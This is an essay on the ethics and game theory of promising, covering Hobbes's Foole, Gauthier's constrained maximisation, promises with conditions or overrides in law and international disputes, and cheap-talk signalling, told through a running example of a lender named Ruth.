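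Even with accurate records, the Foole can't be sure how his neighbours will respond to them. If they keep covenants with everybody regardless of past conduct, he can cheat them for as long as he likes. If hardly anyone keeps covenants, he has few honest partners to lose. Hobbes simply assumes that the community rewards people who keep covenants and punishes those who don't, and Vanderschraaf concludes that Hobbes's reply to the Foole is inconclusive.

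These conditions help explain why declaring the doctrine is so much more dangerous than acting on it. When a man tells a meeting that he will cheat his helpers whenever it benefits him, everyone present learns this about him and can see that the others have learned it too. Nobody has to trace a breach to him or decide whether to believe an accuser. If he says nothing and cheats Ruth, she might be the only person who knows, and he can always tell people she is lying.

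Vanderschraaf offers two replies to the Invisible Foole. The first is that he might be exposed, for instance by losing his ring, and a community might forgive ordinary cheats who make amends but never forgive anyone it catches using a ring. If the chance of exposure in each period is high enough, and people care enough about future dealings, the Foole does better to keep his covenants. The second is that even if exposure is impossible, the community can punish him without knowing who he is. Each victim of an untraceable breach may lose patience and refuse to perform for anyone again. The people this victim then lets down may do the same, until nobody keeps covenants and the Foole has no one left to cheat.

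Vanderschraaf admits both replies are inconclusive, since the Foole has no prior reason to expect neighbours as unforgiving as this. The threat of general collapse also seems weakest where concealment is easiest. A single mysterious default might well make everyone in a village of thirty people stop lending, but banks in a city write off untraced fraud every day and keep lending, so one more fraud would make no difference the Foole could notice.

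### What hiding costs the person who hides

The Invisible Foole cares only about goods such as money and other people's labour. Socrates tries to answer the shepherd's story by arguing that injustice corrupts the soul, but this Foole would dismiss that claim as meaningless. Robson adds guilt and a bleak view of other people to the harms in Hobbes's case. These are also internal to the wrongdoer, but they are ordinary psychological harms that we can recognise without a theory of the soul.

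Robson thinks guilt is heaviest for a person's earliest breaches and lighter for each one after. He suggests that if the guilt at the start is bad enough, nobody could rationally break his first covenant. A person would have to break one irrationally before it could become rational to break another, so a perfectly rational person with a strong conscience would never break a covenant.

That conclusion holds only if Ruth's borrower considers one breach at a time. A well-hidden default was worth £50 to him on average. Suppose he would pay £150 to be rid of the guilt from his first default, £60 for the second, and £20 for each one after that. He is £110 worse off after two defaults, but each further default leaves him £30 better off, so by the sixth he is £10 ahead. If he could foresee this, he might accept the early guilt for the sake of the later gains. Robson can reply that carelessness follows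 once the guilt has gone, though he concedes that some covenant-breakers get better at hiding with practice. He adds that nobody can know beforehand how his own conscience will react, which is a reason for caution.

The bleak view of other people can trouble even a Foole who is never caught. Each time he cheats someone unnoticed, he learns how easily others could be cheating him. He can put one or two successes down to luck, but fifty give him good evidence that people can hide such things, and he may come to suspect his business partners and friends. The better he is at hiding his cheating, the stronger his grounds for suspicion. This harm falls mainly on people who hide their exceptions, because someone who had always announced his own would not have learned from experience how well hiding them works.

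Robson raises the objection that where nearly everyone cheats, a suspicious man may be right to cheat first. He replies that if the man's neighbours think much as he does, keeping his own covenants gives him evidence that they will keep theirs. But this is a reason to keep his covenants only if people should choose acts because they are evidence of good results, even when the acts don't cause those results, and decision theorists disagree about that.

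### Dispositions that other people can partly see

Lovett suggests that Hobbes was trying to give the Foole a different kind of answer, which is that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent in the future. The silent borrower wants to remain free to decide whether to pay when the debt is due. On Lovett's reading, Hobbes would tell him that he might do better without that freedom. But giving it up will help him get a loan only if Ruth can tell that he has done so.

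David Gauthier developed this kind of answer in detail. Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole* quotes his complaint that Hobbes ties reason too directly to benefit. Gauthier thought Hobbes needed to say that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it doesn't benefit the person who keeps it, as long as he benefits from being disposed to keep it. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he distinguished two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for himself. A constrained maximiser gives up that aim to keep fair and mutually beneficial agreements, provided he expects his partners to do the same. A man who repays Ruth because he wants another loan next year is still a straightforward maximiser, since he has only taken a longer view of his own advantage.

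If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers, because they would cooperate only with each other and leave straightforward maximisers no one to exploit. If dispositions were completely hidden, the silent Foole would do better. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. He worked out how accurate those judgements must be for constrained maximisers to do better.

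Suppose an agent gets 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if neither does, and 0 if his partner exploits him, where 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Let r be the share of constrained agents in the population. When two constrained agents meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, q is the chance that the straightforward agent exploits him.

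Everyone can count on u′, the result when nobody cooperates. A constrained agent meets another constrained agent with probability r, and with probability p they then cooperate, which raises his payoff by u″ − u′. He meets a straightforward agent with probability 1 − r, and with probability q he then loses the u′ he would otherwise have had. His average payoff is

u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′.

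A straightforward agent does better than u′ only when he meets a constrained agent and exploits him, which raises his payoff from u′ to 1. His average is

u′ + r × q × (1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the constrained agent's average is higher. Taking u′ from both sides and dividing by r × q × (u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term compares what an agent gains by exploiting a partner with what he gains by cooperating. It is always greater than 1, so constrained agents must recognise each other more often than straightforward agents exploit them, however many constrained agents there are. The second term is the loss from meeting straightforward agents, which rises as constrained agents become rarer.

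With u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and half the population constrained, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the ratio is exactly 3 and both kinds of agent average 0.4. If q falls to 0.1, constrained agents average about 0.42 and straightforward agents about 0.37. If only one agent in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, so honesty is hard to establish where it is rare.

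The ratio also shows how well people need to judge one another. Suppose each agent independently judges a partner's disposition correctly with probability a. Two constrained agents then recognise each other with probability a², and a straightforward agent fools a constrained one with probability 1 − a. When half the population is constrained, constraint is worthwhile only if a²/(1 − a) exceeds 3, which requires a to be above about 0.79. People who have traded with each other for twenty years might judge that well, but Ruth probably couldn't after one conversation with an acquaintance. If she were right only half the time, the ratio would be 0.5, and constraint would not be worthwhile even if almost everyone were constrained.

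If people judge others well enough, the silent borrower does worse than he would without his secret exception, because enough lenders see through him and turn him down. He therefore has a reason to change his disposition, whereas on Hoekstra's reading Hobbes gave him a reason only to hide it. He still gains by keeping quiet if people judge badly.

A constrained maximiser also makes an exception for people he expects to cheat him, and won't cooperate with them. But he can announce this exception without losing the partners he wants, because saying "I will keep my word to anyone who would keep theirs to me" would put off only those who planned to cheat him.

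### Whether a good disposition makes each act reasonable

Gauthier's condition treats r, the share of constrained agents, as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works at best for a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on all their choices, so no one can treat it as fixed. Franssen adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which the calculation leaves out.

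Most of the criticism concerns a different step. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument as starting from the claim that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition and concluding that, once someone has it, acting on it towards similar people is rational too. Critics deny that the second claim follows from the first. A shopkeeper, for example, might be disposed to chase any thief, whatever the danger. Thieves know this and stay away, so the disposition serves him well. One night a stranger who has never heard of him takes a £5 bottle of wine and shows him a gun. The shopkeeper may have been wise to acquire the disposition, but chasing this thief would still be foolish.

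The borrower faces the same difficulty when he has to pay. His honest disposition has already benefited him by persuading Ruth to lend. If he doesn't expect to deal with her again or to lose his good name, he gains nothing more by paying £100. Zenzinger, drawing on the philosopher Richmond Campbell, shows how this could undo the scheme. If people can change their dispositions, a constrained agent gains by becoming a straightforward one as soon as his partner has cooperated. A partner who foresees this change won't cooperate.

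Zenzinger thinks that Gauthier therefore needs agents who give up the ability to change, and offers an argument on Gauthier's behalf. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to do whatever is necessary to make it effective, and this one is effective only in someone who cannot drop it. But if the borrower cannot drop it, he has no choice about repaying Ruth, and it is unclear why anyone should call the repayment rational. If he can drop it, he can ask the Foole's question again.

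Ruth's threshold of 0.8 is about how likely the borrower is to repay, so she doesn't need repayment to be rational. A man who would repay out of stubborn habit, against his own interest, is a good risk. She has more to fear from a borrower who keeps asking whether his habits still serve him, because he has a year to notice that his habit of repaying has already got him the loan.

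## Conditions inside a promise and reasons to break it

Ruth cannot see her borrower's disposition, but she can study the terms he offers. If he states an exception, he may be limiting what he promises, or he may be warning her that he would break a promise he has made unconditionally. The difference is easy to state, but someone who wants to be able to default has reason to blur it.

### Who has a complaint afterwards

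Suppose Ruth is moving house on Saturday and her friend Tom tells her, "I will help unless my daughter is ill." If his daughter falls ill, Ruth loses his help but has no complaint against him. He may express regret, but he owes her no apology. If he tells her instead, "I promise to help, but I would break the promise if something better came up," and then goes to a concert, he owes her an apology and perhaps the cost of hiring someone at short notice.

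Ruth can also tell the two apart in advance by asking whether Tom would need her permission to stay away. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a promise gives the person who receives it temporary authority over what the promisor does in some matter. Tom would have to ask Ruth to let him off if he had a concert ticket, but he would only have to let her know if his child were sick.

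A person can have a complaint about a broken promise even if she never finds out and loses nothing. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, imagines two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, on a plane that has sat on the tarmac for hours. At Brendan's request, Alyssa promises to write a one-star review of the airline. He will never learn whether she wrote it, and one more bad review will change nothing. Liberman thinks Alyssa still has at least a weak obligation to write it, while granting that intuitions are unclear when so little is at stake. If Alyssa had instead said "I will if I'm still angry tomorrow" and woken up calm, she would have had no obligation to write it.

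### Conditions that nobody mentions

Tom may not have needed to mention his daughter. If he had simply said "I'll come" and then spent Saturday morning with her in an emergency ward, few people would think he had wronged Ruth. Philosophers agree about such cases but explain them differently. Rawls included "excusing conditions" in the rule of promising itself, so he would say that the rule excuses Tom. Scanlon's principle requires people to do what they have deliberately assured someone they will do, "in the absence of special justification", unless the other person consents to their not doing it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in a passage Liberman quotes, thought people need so badly to rely on one another that scarcely any advantage could outweigh the harm of violating "absolutely definite engagements". He allowed for unusual cases, though, and would say that Tom has a good enough reason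 to break his promise.

They differ more over whether a promisor may add to the list of excuses. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls compared promising to baseball, where striking out exists only because the rules define it. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would seem to be joking. Rawls thought that a man who explained a broken promise only by saying that breaking it was best on the whole would similarly seem not to know what a promise is. The practice of promising allows various excuses but excludes this one, because people make promises so that the promisor will not decide the question afresh when the time comes to act.

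Rawls's argument leaves open which excuses the practice of promising allows, and his later book gives little detail about them. The argument also allows two people to agree on different terms, just as ballplayers could agree to play with four strikes. Tom could openly offer to come unless staying away would be best on the whole, and Ruth could accept. But he can't say "I promise to come" and expect her to have assumed that condition.

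Joseph Raz's account of promising explains why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that a promise gives the promisor a reason to do the promised act and a further reason, which he calls an exclusionary reason, not to act on most of the considerations against it. Tom's promise never excluded the emergency ward, but it was supposed to exclude things like a concert. So when he says he would go to a concert anyway, Ruth learns that his promises exclude less than promises usually do.

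How much Ruth learns from his conditions depends on how large a benefit he would require before breaking his promise. W. D. Ross imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee if the promisor kept it and 1,001 for somebody else if he broke it, with every side effect already counted. Ross held that, by common-sense morality, the promisor should keep it, and that only a much greater benefit would justify breaking it. Peter Singer, whom Liberman also quotes, wants people to have a habit of keeping promises "unless there is a clear disutility in doing so" that outweighs the good of the practice and of the expectations it raises. Ruth learns almost nothing from hearing that a man would break his word to prevent a disaster, because she already assumed it, but she learns a great deal if he says he would break it for a gain of one unit in a thousand.

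### Rewording an override as a condition

Someone might object that the distinction is only one of wording, because Tom can turn any override into a condition. He can replace "I promise to come, but would break the promise if something better came up" with "I promise to come unless something better comes up". He will turn up on the same Saturdays either way, so Ruth is just as likely to get help.

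The rewording doesn't change what Tom does, but it reduces what he owes Ruth. She could demand an apology for the concert under the first sentence but not under the second. The second is therefore a worse offer, and she may refuse it or ask for something in return for accepting it. Tom also has to reword the promise before she relies on him. If he made it without a condition on Monday, he can't claim on Saturday that it had one.

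There is also a limit to how broad a promise's conditions can be. Suppose Tom reserves the right to stay away for any reason that seems good to him. If this is an override, he has made a real promise while frankly admitting that he is unreliable, and Ruth can still complain if he stays away. If it is a condition, he has only said "I will come unless I decide not to", which promises nothing. Hobbes remarked that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release". Tom's condition likewise leaves him the power to release himself, even though he is speaking to Ruth.

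### Four features that matter more than the wording

The objection is right that Ruth should not judge an exception mainly by its grammar. Almost anyone would accept "I promise to come, but I would break the promise if my daughter were in hospital", even though it contains an override. "I will come unless I'm not in the mood" contains only a condition, but it is nearly worthless as a promise. Four other features explain the difference.

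A condition's effect on trust depends partly on whether anyone else can observe its trigger. Suppose Tom promises Ruth that he will come on Saturday, either "unless it is raining at eight" or "unless I have a migraine". It rains on one Saturday in ten, he has a migraine on one in ten, and on one in five he would rather stay in bed. Ruth can check for rain by looking out of the window, so with the rain clause he comes nine times in ten if he cares about being caught in a lie. With the migraine clause, a Tom who is willing to lie comes only when he is both well and willing to get up, a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the stakes were those of her loan, where she needs 0.8, Ruth should accept the rain clause and refuse the migraine clause, even though rain and migraines are equally common.

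It also matters who judges whether the condition has been met. The whole street may see Tom limping, but someone still has to decide whether his back is too bad for lifting wardrobes. If he says "unless my doctor tells me not to lift", that decision is made by someone with no stake in whether he helps. If he decides for himself, he may let Ruth down without being dishonest, because a bad back tends to feel worse when there is a wardrobe to carry.

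It also matters whether the agent can trigger the condition himself. Tom could trigger "unless I have to work" by volunteering for a shift on Friday afternoon, even though the manager writes the rota and it is posted on the wall. The Privy Council in London decided a case on this point in 1935. A company in Canada had hired a trawler, which it could not use for its kind of fishing without a licence. It was running five such boats but received only three licences, which it gave to its other boats. It then claimed that the lack of a licence had ended the hire. The judges held that it still had to pay, because it had chosen to leave the boat without one.

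The last feature is what the agent owes when he uses the exception. Tom might say, "I will come unless I get a better offer, and then I will pay for a removal man." Ruth can't verify the offer, Tom judges whether it is better, and he is free to look for one, but her furniture gets moved either way. Similarly, if a borrower who uses his exception must still return her £80 on the day and may withhold only the £20 she would have gained, she loses nothing except a year's use of the money. Her threshold becomes 0/(20 + 0), or zero, and she can accept an exception as wide as he likes. An obligation to cover the other person's loss can therefore make up for weakness in the other three features.

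Tom's wording still determines what he owes when neither of them has thought to discuss it, and whether he can say he keeps his promises. But Ruth should care more about these four facts about his exception than about whether he worded it as a condition inside the promise or as a reason to break it.

### Promises that courts will not enforce

Courts have to resolve these problems when they decide what a disappointed promisee can claim. American lawyers use the term "illusory promise" for words that sound like a commitment but leave the speaker free to do as he pleases. In *Strong v. Sheffield*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1895, a wife guaranteed her husband's overdue debt. In return, the creditor said he would hold the note until such time as he wanted his money, and he waited about two years before asking for it. The court held that the wife owed nothing, because the creditor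 had not promised to wait and could have demanded payment the next day. The fact that he did wait could not stand in for a promise.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957) cites a similar rule in the French Civil Code, under which an obligation is null if it is subject to a "potestative condition" on the debtor's side, meaning one that depends on the debtor's own will. Lauterpacht adds that French courts would not enforce a contract to buy goods at a price the parties were to agree later, whereas courts in some other countries would complete the same open promise by fixing a reasonable price themselves.

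Courts accept some conditions that a party judges for himself. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never been committed to anything. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. If he had pretended to be dissatisfied with them, he would have broken the contract, and a court could have heard evidence of the pretence, such as proof that he had since found cheaper land. So a self-judged condition can be part of a real commitment if someone else can check whether the agent judged honestly.

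### When one side says it may not perform

An illusory promise has a condition so wide that it leaves no commitment. American sales law also covers valid commitments that one party casts doubt on. Suppose a mill has contracted to supply a bakery with flour every month for a year. In June it writes that it will deliver nothing after August, which lawyers call a repudiation. Under section 2-610 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, the bakery need not wait until September to respond. If losing the later deliveries would substantially impair the value of the contract, it may suspend its own performance and pursue its remedies for breach at once, or give the mill a commercially reasonable time to change its mind.

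Now suppose the mill writes only that it would stop delivering if another customer offered a much better price. It has announced an override condition but hasn't refused to perform, and the better offer may never come. Under Section 2-609, if the bakery has reasonable grounds for insecurity, it may demand in writing adequate assurance that the mill will perform. Until it receives that assurance, the bakery may, if commercially reasonable, withhold any performance for which it has not already received the agreed return. If the mill doesn't give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed thirty days, it has repudiated the contract.

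The drafters explain in their official commentary on the section that the response a statement deserves can depend on who makes it. After a defective delivery, a seller of good repute may need only to promise that it won't happen again, while a known corner-cutter who made the same promise might have to post a guarantee. An announced exception therefore gives others reason to ask whether they can rely on the agent, and the agent's record affects how much he must do to reassure them.

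The section refers to grounds that "arise", and American courts have generally been unwilling to count a risk that the worried party already knew about when it signed. If the mill had mentioned its attitude to better offers during the negotiations, the bakery could have walked away or asked for a lower price. Hobbes's rule on when a new fear voids a covenant works the same way. These sections cover only sales of goods, so Ruth couldn't invoke them against her borrower, though many American courts apply a similar rule to other contracts. She could still copy the procedure by asking her borrower what he meant by a worrying remark and what he will put up as security.

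### Deciding for oneself who is a heretic

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke observed that no sect openly teaches that people need not keep their promises, because the authorities would immediately act against any that did. But he thought some sects taught the same thing in other words, by holding that faith need not be kept with heretics. Since these sects could declare anyone a heretic "whensoever they think fit", Locke concluded that they were claiming "the privilege of breaking faith". He held that a ruler had no duty to tolerate them.

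Protestants who made this accusation usually had the Catholic Church in mind. They often cited the reformer Jan Hus, whom the authorities burned at Constance in 1415 although King Sigismund had given him a safe-conduct. Catholic writers denied that their church taught any such doctrine. Locke's reasoning holds whether or not the charge was fair, because it applies to anyone who claims both this exception and the power to define it.

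The exception covers everybody, because the person who made the promise can trigger it just by calling someone a heretic. It looks narrow only because most of the people a merchant deals with are not heretics. If an independent court kept a public list of heretics, a merchant could check it for his own name before shipping goods. He might still find the doctrine hateful, but he would know whether his cargo was at risk.

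### Norway borrows a French exception

Governments use self-judged exceptions too, and one came before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, in 1957. States can agree in advance to let the Court decide their future disputes with other states that have done the same. France had agreed, but had excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction, as understood by the Government of the French Republic". It then sued Norway on behalf of French investors who held Norwegian bonds and wanted payment in gold, which Norwegian legislation did not allow. Norway's own agreement had no such exclusion, but these agreements are reciprocal, so Norway could use France's. Norway declared that it understood the bonds to be a domestic matter, and the Court accepted this and declined to hear the case.

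Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge, agreed that the Court could not hear the case but thought the majority had given the wrong reason. He argued that France had never validly accepted the Court's authority, partly because the Court's Statute gives the Court itself the power to settle any dispute about its jurisdiction. He also argued, more generally, that a government bound only as far as it considers itself bound has undertaken no obligation, and that its declaration is a statement "of a political principle and purpose".

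He did not object to wide exceptions in themselves. He wrote that governments were free to limit the Court's jurisdiction so drastically that little remained, provided that the Court decided whether a dispute fell within what was left. But the width of this exception made the problem worse. States mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws, so a government could call almost any dispute about its conduct a domestic matter without obvious bad faith.

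The strongest reply is that a government must use such an exception in good faith, so it has still promised something. Lauterpacht had taken this view in a 1953 report, but he withdrew it here. He now thought that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can find that a party has violated it, and France had reserved that decision for itself. Good faith could make the Californian developer's promise real because he had to answer to a court, but it could not do the same for France's.

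Many treaties bind states although no court has authority to interpret them. Lauterpacht answered this objection by arguing that under those treaties neither side has the right to impose its own reading on the other. If two states disagree about an ordinary treaty, each can go on insisting that the other is in breach. But Norway's opinion that the bonds were a domestic matter ended the argument, whether or not the opinion was correct. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* also expresses serious doubts that Norway's position was enough by itself to exclude the Court's jurisdiction.

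Lauterpacht wrote only for himself, and neither France nor Norway had asked the Court to rule on whether the exception was valid. A declaration without legal force may also still be useful to those who rely on it. Its defenders said that reputation and public opinion would restrain governments, and Norway's conduct gives them some support. Norway relied mainly on other arguments and only secondarily on the exception it borrowed from France. Lauterpacht attributed this to a reluctance to depend on a government's bare assertion of its will. But Norway never withdrew the exception, and it won the case. France also learned that any state it sued could invoke the exception France had written for its own protection.

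He thought that governments were otherwise moving away from such clauses. Perhaps six of the more than two hundred dispute-settlement treaties in a United Nations survey covering 1928 to 1948 let a party decide for itself whether a dispute was covered. He returned to the question two years later in Switzerland's case against the United States (International Court of Justice, 1959), because the American acceptance contained the same kind of exception.

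### An exception that outsiders can partly review

Trade law offers a middle course between a condition that an outsider judges and one that the agent judges alone. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagreed for decades about who should judge whether this exception applied. When the United States banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, it told the other members that each country decided this for itself. Nicaragua replied that the idea that it could threaten the United States was absurd.

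*Russia—Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first World Trade Organization panel ruling on whether a panel can review a country's use of Article XXI, the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing its border with Ukraine. The goods had to travel through Belarus under seal, and Russia banned some of them altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia asked the panel to note only that it had invoked Article XXI. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel had no authority to review the matter.

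The panel divided the decisions under the exception between panels and the state, refusing to read the article as "an outright potestative condition", the kind the French Civil Code had ruled out for debtors. A panel determines, as matters of fact, whether an emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a matter of security. The panel also checks that the measure has at least a plausible connection with those interests. After that, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

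Russia passed every part of this test. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation between the two countries involved armed conflict, and restrictions on crossing the border were not an implausible response. Russia had said very little about the emergency, describing it partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The WTO panel found this just enough, but added that the further an emergency was from war, the more fully a state would have to explain itself.

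Of the four features, the panel dealt well with whether others can observe the trigger, and it divided the task of judging it. It did not consider who had caused the trigger, holding that responsibility for the emergency was irrelevant. The trade specialists on the panel had good reason not to assign blame for a war, but their approach allows a state that starts a conflict to use it to excuse itself from its trade commitments, whereas the company that left its own trawler without a licence had to pay.

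During the negotiations in 1947, the Australian delegate asked whether countries harmed by a measure taken under the security exception would have any recourse. The American delegate answered that they could not call the measure a violation, but should still be able "to seek redress of some kind". Article XXI would then resemble Tom's offer to pay for a removal man, in that the state breaks no promise but still owes something. The panel used the exchange as evidence that security measures remain open to dispute settlement, but it awarded Ukraine nothing.

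Such a review may not give much protection. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives behind Russia's restrictions and questions whether they were a plausible security measure. If that is right, a state can pass the plausibility test while pursuing the economic interests that the test should screen out. However, the panel's survey found that most governments that had invoked the emergency clause had done so over armed conflicts or acute crises, not to protect their industries. They showed this restraint even though many of them believed that nobody could review their decision, so Lauterpacht's "vanishing point" of obligation may be less dangerous in practice than in law. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from good faith and how much from fear that trading partners would copy a bad example.

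The review has since become weaker, regardless of how the exception is worded, because the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. Members have not agreed on new appointments, and the United States has blocked the selection process a hundred times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling does not take effect. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). Many other governments have chosen not to appeal so that rulings against them could take effect. An exporter who wants to know whether a country's security exception is open to review now has to consider whether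 that government would appeal a ruling against it.

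## What a stated exception tells the person who relies

An exporter who worries about a country's security exception can read the treaty and look up how the government has used it. Ruth has little more than her borrower's words. Suppose he says, "I will repay unless there is an emergency." Ruth can judge what the exception tells her by comparing what she believes about him after hearing it with what she would have believed if he had left it out. Comparing him with a man who is certain to repay is less useful, because the exception could then only count against him, and she has never met such a man and could not identify one. How the exception changes her belief depends on which other borrowers state one like it.

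### The same words in two populations

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 400 people ask for loans like the one Ruth is considering. Half are firm and default only 2% of the time. A quarter keep their word outside emergencies and default 5% of the time. The remaining quarter are opportunists, who default 40% of the time. Ruth can't tell the opportunists from the others by their manner. Of the 400, 351 will repay, so before a borrower says anything, she should put his chance of repaying at about 88%, which is above her reliance threshold of 80%.

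To work out what she should think once he has spoken, she can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(type | statement) = P(type) × P(statement | type) / P(statement).

The probability that a speaker who says this belongs to a given type is that type's share of the population, times the chance that someone of that type would say it, divided by the chance that a randomly chosen person would.

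In Case A, firm borrowers and opportunists both promise flatly, and only the people who make an exception for emergencies mention one. Three quarters of all borrowers therefore promise flatly. Of these, two thirds are firm (0.5/0.75) and one third are opportunists. Firm borrowers repay 98% of the time and opportunists 60%, so a flat promise has an 85.3% chance of being kept (2/3 × 0.98 + 1/3 × 0.6). Borrowers who state an exception repay 95% of the time.

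In Case B, the opportunists also mention emergencies, so only firm borrowers now make flat promises, which they keep 98% of the time. Half the people who mention emergencies are opportunists, so the probability that a qualified promise is kept is only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 77.5%.

| | Flat promise kept | Promise with an exception kept |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: opportunists promise flatly | 85.3% | 95% |
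| Case B: opportunists state the exception | 98% | 77.5% |

A man who really would default only in an emergency is equally reliable and says the same thing in both cases. Yet Ruth should lend to him in Case A and turn him away in Case B, where she would lose an average of £2.50 per loan to people who say what he says. In Case A, a more cautious lender who needed a 90% chance of repayment would refuse everyone who promised to repay without stating an exception, and lend only to people who had told her what would make them default.

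Which case is more realistic probably depends on the setting. Confidence tricksters rarely hedge, because they want to sound like the most dependable people their victims know. But a builder who never means to finish on time may prefer to say "Friday, all being well". Ruth could tell which case she is in if someone had kept records of what past borrowers said and whether they paid, but she can't tell from the sentence alone.

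### Why neither pattern lasts

Suppose that borrowers can change their wording freely, and that lenders offer larger loans to people they trust more. In Case A, the opportunists will notice that people who mention emergencies get larger loans, and will start doing the same. In Case B, they will notice that mentioning emergencies gets them smaller loans, and will go back to promising to repay without exception. Either way, the statement they adopt becomes less reliable and the one they abandon becomes more reliable.

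If everyone else keeps describing themselves truthfully, the opportunists stop switching between the two statements when lenders trust both equally. With these numbers, that happens when about 74 of the 100 opportunists promise flatly and the other 26 state the exception. Borrowers in both groups then repay about 88% of the time, the rate Ruth expected before anyone spoke. She can still tell that a man who mentions emergencies isn't one of the firm borrowers, but this no longer helps her predict whether he will pay.

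Borrowers need a reason to change their story. If Ruth offers every borrower the same £80 on the same terms, Case A can last, because she lends to both groups and the opportunists gain nothing by changing theirs. Case B is more fragile because it also gives honest borrowers a reason to change. Those who would default only in an emergency are losing loans because opportunists state the same exception, and they could get the loans by dropping it. If they did, the opportunists would follow, and Ruth would hear only promises without exceptions.

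### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call statements like these cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding messages that nobody can verify but that may affect what the listener believes. They use an example to show when cheap talk is informative. A company wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job needs high ability, and an able person would do the undemanding one badly out of boredom. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

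A borrower who wants the money is like Sally when she wants the better-paid job, because he would like Ruth to think him reliable whether or not he is. A statement about what someone will do later must also pass a second test: being believed must give the speaker a reason to do it. If Susan and Roberto want to eat together, Susan's statement about which restaurant she is going to passes, because Roberto will go there if he believes her, and that gives her a reason to go too. "I will repay" fails, because being believed gets the borrower his £80 but gives him no new reason to return it.

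Many people are neither as straightforward as Susan nor as self-serving as the opportunists. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed speakers whose interests partly match their listener's, and found that such speakers in effect report only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.)

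Suppose Ruth's friend Tom may help her move house, and as far as she knows, his chance of turning up is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He likes to seem dependable, so he wants her to think the chance is 0.1 higher than it is. He doesn't want her to overestimate it by much more than that, because she would then hire nobody and be stranded if he stayed at home. If he gave her an exact figure, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and she would learn to subtract that as well.

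But he can truthfully choose between "I probably can't" and "I should be able to". Suppose Ruth takes the first to mean a chance below 0.3 and the second a chance above it. Her best estimates are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. If Tom's real chance is 0.3, he would like her to believe 0.4, which is halfway between her two estimates, so he doesn't mind which she believes. He prefers the lower estimate if his chance is below 0.3 and the higher one if it is above, so he never gains by lying. If he wants to exaggerate by a larger amount b instead of 0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.5 − 2b. It reaches zero at b = 0.25, and Ruth can then learn nothing from what he says.

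So a vague exception from a friend can be quite informative. When Tom says "I'll come unless things get busy", his friend can learn whether he is in the lower range or the upper one, because he has no motive to mislead her. The same words from a stranger who wants her money are much less informative.

An admission avoids the problem as long as it really does make the speaker look worse, because people don't usually lie to their own disadvantage. If stating an exception loses a man loans, Ruth can believe that he has at least that exception, though he may have others. But once lenders start to reward candour, as they would in Case A, claiming an exception becomes another way to get a loan, and she has to treat it like any other sales talk.

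In theory, Ruth could also ignore everything borrowers say. They would then have no reason to choose their words carefully, so she would be right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. In their view, listeners start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

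### Why real promises carry some weight

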